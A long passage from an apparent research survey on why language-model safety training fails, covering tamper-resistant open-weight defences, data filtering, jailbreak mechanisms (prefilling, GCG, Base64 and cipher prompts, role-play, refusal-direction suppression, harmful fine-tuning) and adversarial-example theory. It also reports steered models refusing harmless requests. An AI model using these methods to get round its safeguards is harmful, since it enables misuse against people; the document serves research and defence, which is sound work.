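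The knowledge results did not hold up. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published TAR biosecurity model and a second defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful requests into noise. Their team included Carlini, who had helped break many of the image defences. They reran each of the original attacks five times with the original code, changing only the random seed.

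Researchers repeated three attacks on TAR, running each five times. The original paper had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. In the new tests, the highest-scoring run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. RepNoise also failed, and at two of the training settings its worst run produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The originally reported figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so the defenders had reported real results, but an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the most dangerous model.

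According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, TAR seemed to have resisted some attacks because it made the first steps of retraining unstable, which wrecked the attacker's model. They got round this with a small change that steadied the training. This resembles the obfuscated gradients of 2018, when image defences disrupted the attacker's search for adversarial examples but did not remove them. TAR, too, apparently left most of the knowledge in the model. Retraining on biology text that the defence was supposed to leave alone brought much of it back. An earlier version of the TAR model scored above 45% without retraining when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format.

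A revised version fixed that fault, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original.

An attacker may not need to retrain a model that has been protected against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that these defences assume a model must learn harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, when pretraining has already taught it much of what an attacker wants. Simpler, well-known attacks raised the success rate on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three benchmarks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues for wider testing, because people who run a model themselves can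 manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

Tests of these defences are also easier to get wrong than tests of image defences. Rando and colleagues note that the attack searches over the model's weights, often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an input, and that the tester has many more settings to choose. Researchers usually report how many training steps a defence survives. This is the closest equivalent to the perturbation bound ε, but it is a much weaker standard because two attacks with the same number of steps can have very different results.

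### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem, because retraining cannot bring back knowledge the model never had, and the attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from the beginning. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a trained classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering with both steps took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

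The filtered models did no better than chance on biosecurity questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not accidentally restore the missing knowledge, but the same training quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the defence that disrupts harmful internal patterns.

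This is the strongest result for any open-weight defence discussed here, but 10,000 steps is still a small amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to get than the computing power. The test questions and related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous information could be harder to assemble. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI assistants will make attacks easier by doing the engineering for the attacker.

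O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when it was put in the prompt. An attacker could therefore connect such a model to a search engine or a folder of papers. This is less dangerous if the information is easy to find, since the attacker could read it directly, but a capable model might still help interpret it. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model blocked this use of supplied text, until the attacker also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

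Filtering the training data doesn't protect refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and earlier studies had found the filtered models more vulnerable to some prompt attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a willingness to insult people or go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering is much better suited to preventing help with biological weapons than with harassment or fraud. It may also work poorly against hacking, because so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

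The experiments used small models that had no chat training and answered multiple-choice questions about a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also taught models false information about the subject, which worked no better than filtering alone. In another line of research, Anthropic confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights that the developer can delete after training. A company could then keep the full version for trusted users and release a version without that knowledge.

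Because a developer cannot recall released weights, it has to find out before release what a model can do without its refusals. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers were testing this thoroughly, and noted that Meta generally published no figures on dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. OpenAI's study of worst-case risks from gpt-oss, published later that year, was an exception.

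## Explanations from how safety training works

Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks both draw on knowledge a model already has. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why safety training only weakly prevents this. They concern what developers train for, which part of an answer the training affects, what happens inside the model when it refuses, and how probable a harmful answer remains after training.

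### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways. One, which they call competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a user can tell the model to start its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The model obeys because the instruction is harmless in itself and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal almost never follows such an opening in ordinary text, so pretraining then favours an answer.

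The conflict also appears in the training objective. To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI rewarded answers that people preferred but penalised the model for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities and for predicting ordinary text less well. Any gain in safety therefore had to outweigh those penalties.

Mismatched generalisation is the other failure. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model learns to read codes, rare languages and odd formats that its refusal examples never included. It can then understand a request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without having learned to refuse it in that form.

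Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building jailbreaks from them. They ran 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, and on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and labelled every answer by hand. For several attacks, they also made a version without the feature that was supposed to make the attack work.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
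|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Prescribed neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |

The altered versions did worse, as the explanation predicts, but the numbers are small. The rates of 22% and 6% represent seven and two of 32 requests, and the prescribed opening never worked on Claude. The combination is more convincing because it did about as well on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, succeeding on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

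Claude resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. Under those attacks it refused even a harmless request. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked, so training against one pattern had apparently not protected it against others. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case, using attacks that combine techniques the defences can stop individually.

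Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve either problem. The goals would still compete in a model with more data and weights, and new abilities would give attackers more ways to disguise a request unless developers extended safety training to cover them. They had already seen the second effect with requests encoded in Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand but GPT-4 often answered.

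The prediction about abilities has held. Stronger Claude models can read ciphers that weaker ones cannot, and Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding a question successfully and answering it well. The prediction that refusals would lag behind has held only in part. One cipher worked far more often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but standard disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests. The prediction was about scale without broader safety training, so the Opus result doesn't contradict it.

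They also concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot block harmful content it cannot decode. Later work by Zhu and colleagues supports this. They found that some complex ciphers got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier between 52% and 92% of the time, although the models lost about a third of their ability when answering.

The main weakness of this account is that its categories are broad enough to explain almost any jailbreak after the fact. For example, a prompt written in cipher with an instruction to answer in code exploits both gaps in safety training and the model's readiness to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*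 (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third category, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that safety training covers with too few examples. This addition accounts for more attacks but also makes the scheme harder to refute.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied 82 models and found that a model's answers to prompts on one subject helped predict how often attacks on other subjects would succeed. Answers to harmless prompts were about as informative as those from a typical harmful category. This is a partial test of whether the main problem is topics missing from safety training, in which case each model should have its own weak subjects. The results point more to a general readiness to comply than to gaps in particular subjects. They are weaker evidence against Wei and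 colleagues' account, whose clearest examples are gaps in format.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which they call shallow safety alignment. The safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a refusal has begun, even a model with no safety training tends to finish it, because text that starts this way usually continues as a refusal.

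To show this, they gave the same requests to the pretrained Llama 2, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by raising the probability of a few opening words.

To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and pretrained models one token at a time. Both read a harmful request x and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, and each then gave probabilities for the next token. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

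Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the pretrained model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dₖ is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. At the first token, the safety-trained model gives 95% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 5% to one that begins an answer, while the pretrained model does the reverse. The divergence is then 2.65. If the two models split their probabilities 50–50 and 45–55 halfway through the answer, the divergence is only 0.005. The measured divergence was likewise much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had made harmful answers unlikely to start without changing much about how they would continue.

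The usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers don't naturally start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model writes, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for them to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. A model tends to continue in the same vein as the text so far, which makes the training gradients small at late positions, so an update mostly changes the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

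If refusals depend on the opening of the response, anything that changes the opening should defeat them. This fits the success of prefilling and of token searches such as GCG, which both target the opening directly. It also fits the success of repeated sampling, since one first token that doesn't begin a refusal can be enough.

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the training deeper. They trained the safety-trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before switching to the refusal. They mixed in ordinary tasks to keep the model useful.

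| Attack | Success before | Success after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This experiment is stronger evidence than the divergence alone, because the researchers changed the depth of the training and attacks then succeeded less often. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect with another method. That method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did at tokens 20 to 100, and the models also resisted prefilling better.

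GCG still succeeded on 18% to 19% of requests. The researchers did not design a new attack against the deeper training, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Some jailbreaks also don't fit the account well. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that opened with a refusal and then gave a second answer in another persona. The first token was the same with and without the jailbreak, so it could not explain why the jailbreak worked. More generally, the account explains where training puts a refusal but not why a role-play makes the model start differently.

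"Shallow" also describes the model's behaviour better than its detection of harm, which seems to continue even when the model doesn't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, though they showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of an answer.

Deciding early in a response whether to refuse may not be a fault in itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but it keeps the safety decision near the start and replaces the fragile refusal phrase with an explicit assessment and decision. Overwriting that decision could make the answer safer or less safe. So where the decision appears matters less than whether an attacker can change it.

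### A direction for refusal

The third explanation concerns the model's internal computations. As a language model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept such as sentiment or language.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusal. If H is a set of harmful requests, S a set of harmless ones and h(x) the list of numbers at a chosen layer and token after request x, the refusal direction is

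r = (average of h(x) over H) − (average of h(x) over S).

If each average had only three numbers, the averages might be (5, 2, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2, 1) for harmless ones. Their difference is (4, 0, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. The researchers used 128 requests of each kind, computed candidate directions at many layers and tokens, and kept the one that best controlled refusal with the fewest side effects.

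A difference in averages could be a mere correlation, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on the direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Suppressing it made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction barely changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered scores on a test of common misconceptions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found a direction in the same way in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

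On this account, a jailbreak works by weakening the refusal signal. In a small Qwen model, a gibberish suffix that defeated refusals reduced the signal to about its level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Parts of the network that normally took information from the words of the request took it from the suffix instead. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from one suffix in one model.

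Their results also suggest that refusal depends on more than this direction. When the researchers suppressed it in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without a system prompt but to only 4.4% with its standard system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Qwen models showed no such gap. The researchers also say it is unclear whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

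In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched with gradients instead of averages and found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cones, which are sets of directions where any positive combination of a few basic directions controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of requests too vague to answer. The similarity between their directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals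 sharply reduced those refusals, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. A single direction can therefore control refusal well even though it doesn't fully describe it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), the harm signal appears at the request and the refusal signal at the tokens after it.

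A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing even when the model's internal signal that the request is harmful remains intact. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested this in three model families in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and topic and put both into the same role-play. When the role-play defeated a refusal, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two requests stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened just before the answer began. Reversing some of the internal changes caused by the role-play restored refusals, which is evidence that those changes helped cause the failure.

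Not every jailbreak works this way. *HARC* (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals under three attacks. The "Do Anything Now" text suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides a request in code, suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites requests, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, so a weak refusal signal before the answer cannot explain every successful jailbreak. The harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, but too late to change the answer.

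This line of work depends on open models, because researchers need to read and change a model's internal activity. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Researchers can also use the direction to identify what changes inside a model under attack, but not why a particular prompt causes that change.

### Rare behaviours and the right prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, took a mathematical approach. They proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring back any behaviour that safety training has made rare but not impossible. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question and assume that

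- the model, before any prompt, is a mixture P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊, with α greater than zero
- the bad component has an average score of γ or lower after every prompt, where γ is negative
- the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets, so that each sentence sampled from P₋ raises ln(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average, where β is positive.

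The proof rests on how a prompt changes the weights of the two components. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

(α/(1 − α)) · (P₋(s)/P₊(s)).

This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence. Text typical of the bad component is evidence that the bad component is producing it, and the model continues accordingly. If α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 20 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, then each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by 20.

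| Sentences in the prompt | Odds for the bad component | Its share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% |

Six sentences are enough to bring back a one-in-a-million behaviour. In general, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε. In the example β is ln 20, or about 3, so with ε = 0.01 the formula gives 6.6 sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 2.3 sentences, because the length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. A developer who samples 100 answers and keeps the best one adds only about 1.5.

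It is unclear whether real models meet these assumptions. The mixture assumption alone is weak, since anyone can split a model's probabilities into a better and a worse part. The other two are much stronger. A chat model normally gives every token some probability, but this does not mean it contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinct from the rest.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in and fed the copy's sentences to the original. A curve fitted to the early measurements predicted that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, and roughly that many did. A standing instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. So a real model can act much like the mixture for a simple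 trait such as disagreeableness, but the test does not show that it would do so for a long and accurate answer about a weapon.

The theorem fits some attacks better than others. Many-shot prompts, which show a model many examples of compliance, closely resemble the prompts in the proof. Llama 2 occasionally gave harmful answers under repeated sampling, which shows that safety training can leave a behaviour rare but possible. A cipher, by contrast, does not resemble a run of sentences that show bad behaviour, and the proof gives little reason to expect it to work.

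The theorem also allows for defences. It applies only to the model's own probabilities, so a separate safeguard classifier can still block the prompt or the answer. A limit on prompt length could also exclude the prompts that the theorem guarantees exist. Attackers also need to find such a prompt, and the proof builds one by sampling from a component they cannot normally access, though the Llama 2 experiment shows that a substitute can be good enough. A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), studies a different limit, how far any training method can improve a given model under a given measure of good behaviour.

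### Fine-tuning and how the explanations fit together

The shallow account has the most direct evidence on fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack that trains Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and tracked how the model's predictions changed at each token. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Predictions for the first few tokens changed the most, because the safety-trained model had given the harmful openings very low probabilities, which produced a high loss and large gradients.

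They then penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model to summarise conversations, the penalty cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.2% with little loss of quality. Only a company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose this penalty. The deeper training described above did not stop attackers from removing refusals by fine-tuning.

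According to Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changes its internal assessment of how harmful they are. The training seems to weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing, as role-play does for the length of a conversation. This would explain why fine-tuning needs so few examples.

Competing objectives can explain why training on obedience, or on ordinary instructions, weakens refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Such training rewards compliance and does not reinforce refusals. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. Mismatched generalisation explains why the harmful abilities remain recoverable, but not why a handful of updates is enough to recover them. Wolf and colleagues proved their theorem only for fixed weights, so it does not cover harmful fine-tuning, although such fine-tuning can naturally be thought of as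 raising α until a plain request is enough.

For the most part, the four explanations describe the same weakness at different levels. The goals and coverage of training determine what a model learns to refuse. The refusal signal just before the answer affects which opening is likely, and the rest of the answer is usually consistent with the opening. The mixture describes the resulting probabilities but not how the network produces them. Joad and colleagues take a similar view of refusal directions and the finer features within them, calling them "different levels of the same phenomenon".

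The internal measurements also help distinguish the two failures that Wei and colleagues describe. If the goals compete, the harm signal should remain while refusal weakens, as happens under "Do Anything Now". If safety training never covered a disguise, the harm signal may be missing too, as it is under CodeAttack. PAIR doesn't clearly fit either pattern, and three attacks are too few to establish that the measurements correspond to the two failures.

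The explanations disagree about what would fix the problem. Qi and colleagues suggest training that reaches further into the answer, and their results support this much more strongly for prefilling than for GCG. Wei and colleagues think developers may have to build human values into pretraining, because later safety training leaves the conflict between goals in place. If Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold, neither remedy is complete as long as the model has any chance of producing the harmful behaviour. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data comes closest to removing that chance, at least for a model that cannot look the information up.

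## Explanations that apply to classifiers and language models alike

Explanations based on refusal cannot account for adversarial examples in image classifiers, because image classifiers don't refuse requests. But the pixel attack that fools a classifier also makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests, so the two failures may share a deeper cause. Researchers have looked for that cause in the arithmetic of neural networks, in the training data, in the way networks store concepts, and in mathematical limits on what any classifier can do.

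### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation in 2014, in the paper that introduced the one-step gradient attack. Suppose a model computes its score as a weighted sum of n pixel values. An attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then changes by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the change is

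(8/255) · 3,072 · m ≈ 96m.

No value has moved by more than about 3% of the brightness range, but the score has shifted by 96 times the average weight. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights of similar size the typical shift would be about ε · √n · m, or 1.7m. This is why random noise of the same strength usually does no harm. Larger pictures make the attack stronger. With the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph and a bound of 4/255, the shift is about 2,360m.

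Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A deep network trained on adversarial examples mislabelled 17.9% of attacked handwritten digits, while networks trained on random noise mislabelled 86% to 90%, about as many as a network trained on neither. This is consistent with the linear explanation, because random changes almost never line up with the weights.

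*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces, and the explanation seems to require that a picture and its attacked version lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network's slope changes more often along the attack direction than along a random one. It concludes that the linear explanation is false. That goes somewhat too far, because a network whose slope changes often but only slightly can still behave almost linearly. But these changes clearly matter in some networks, such as those that withstood the one-step attack and failed against the multi-step one.

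Adversarial examples don't always depend on the training data. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient can reverse the output of fully connected networks with random weights, though trained networks may behave differently.

Among attacks on language models, the linear explanation best fits altered pictures, since an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. It fits token strings less well. Token searches often use the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap, which treats the model as linear over a large jump. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a search that tried token swaps without any gradient succeeded on 88.0% of requests to a defended Llama 3 8B. When they used gradients to choose the swaps, the average fell to 42.7%, with individual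 runs between 4% and 82%. The linear explanation explains little about role-play and persuasion, because they replace most of the wording instead of adding up tiny changes.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each picture:

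average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.1. The attacker can reverse the sign of a feature that averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, but not of one that averages +1 and −1. Ordinary training teaches a model to use both features, because both improve accuracy and training rewards only accuracy. Many of the fragile features are patterns that people cannot see.

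If fragile features are useful, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, such as one of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set. To a person, every picture still showed the original object and had the wrong label. They trained a new network on only these pictures, then tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

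| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The experiment with fixed labels is the stricter test. When the labels are random, the alteration may slightly strengthen some visible feature of the new class, and the network could learn from that. When every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relied on visible features would classify ordinary dogs as cats.

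The researchers also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness. The same training on unmodified pictures does not, so robustness must depend partly on the data.

Fragile features could also explain why attacks transfer, since separately trained networks would learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from those pictures.

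The online journal Distill published a set of replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain nothing useful. The method looks for a change that makes one network f give a chosen wrong label while ten similar networks fᵢ still give the right one, by minimising

L(f, x′, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, right label).

At ε = 8/255, these changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new examples, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, so the network had learned nothing useful from the changes. With the standard attack, accuracy was still only 23.7%, and the network gave 40.4% of the pictures the wrong label that their class had been given in training, so visible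 features had more influence than fragile ones at that bound.

Nakkiran also trained a network to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black and white are 2 apart, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9. The network memorised the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping the training early left it robust. The task had no fragile features to learn, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

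Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, and had not meant to claim otherwise or to blame the data alone. They argued that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough while models still learn fragile features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which supports their explanation of transfer.

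I think that exchange settled the main point, and later papers mostly refine it.

 

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that a network that learns only from useful features should also develop good general-purpose representations.

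Whether attacks transfer between models is a rough test for applying the distinction between bugs and features to language models. Image jailbreaks almost never transfer between vision-language models, so they look more like Nakkiran's bugs than like features of the data. The GCG strings of 2023 would look more like features if they transferred as well as first reported. Both inferences are weak because Ilyas and colleagues ran the mislabelling experiment only on images.

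Some reworded requests also loosely fit this idea. Refusal training may teach a model to rely on words that often appear in harmful requests. Those words would be a useful but fragile feature, because an attacker can remove them and keep the request harmful. People can see these words, however, unlike a pixel pattern, and might rely on them too.

### Concepts that interfere with one another

A layer that computes d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than this by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network's reading for concept j is

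aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other concepts i.

This sum, called interference, normally stays small because most concepts are absent from any one picture or sentence. The network can learn to ignore small readings. But an attacker can create combinations of concepts that never occur naturally. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 other concepts. Raising all 40 by 0.5 adds 40 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1, to the reading for "cat", even with no cat in the picture. This is the linear argument applied to concepts inside the network instead of pixels.

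Some overlap is unavoidable in common designs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that the image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 labels using 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples. They trained very small networks to store artificial features and varied how often each feature appeared. As the networks began to store more features than they had dimensions, their vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explained.

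Gorton and Lewis reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used the same toy set-up to find out why. Adversarially trained models stored fewer features. They dropped the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues had described, and these were subject to more interference than the features the models kept. If this holds in larger networks, fragile features and interference are two parts of one explanation. It would also help explain why robust classifiers lose accuracy on clean pictures, since they give up useful features.

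The evidence is mixed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates how many features a network uses and finds that adversarial training can increase that number while making the network more robust. By that measure, reducing superposition is not the only way to make a network robust.

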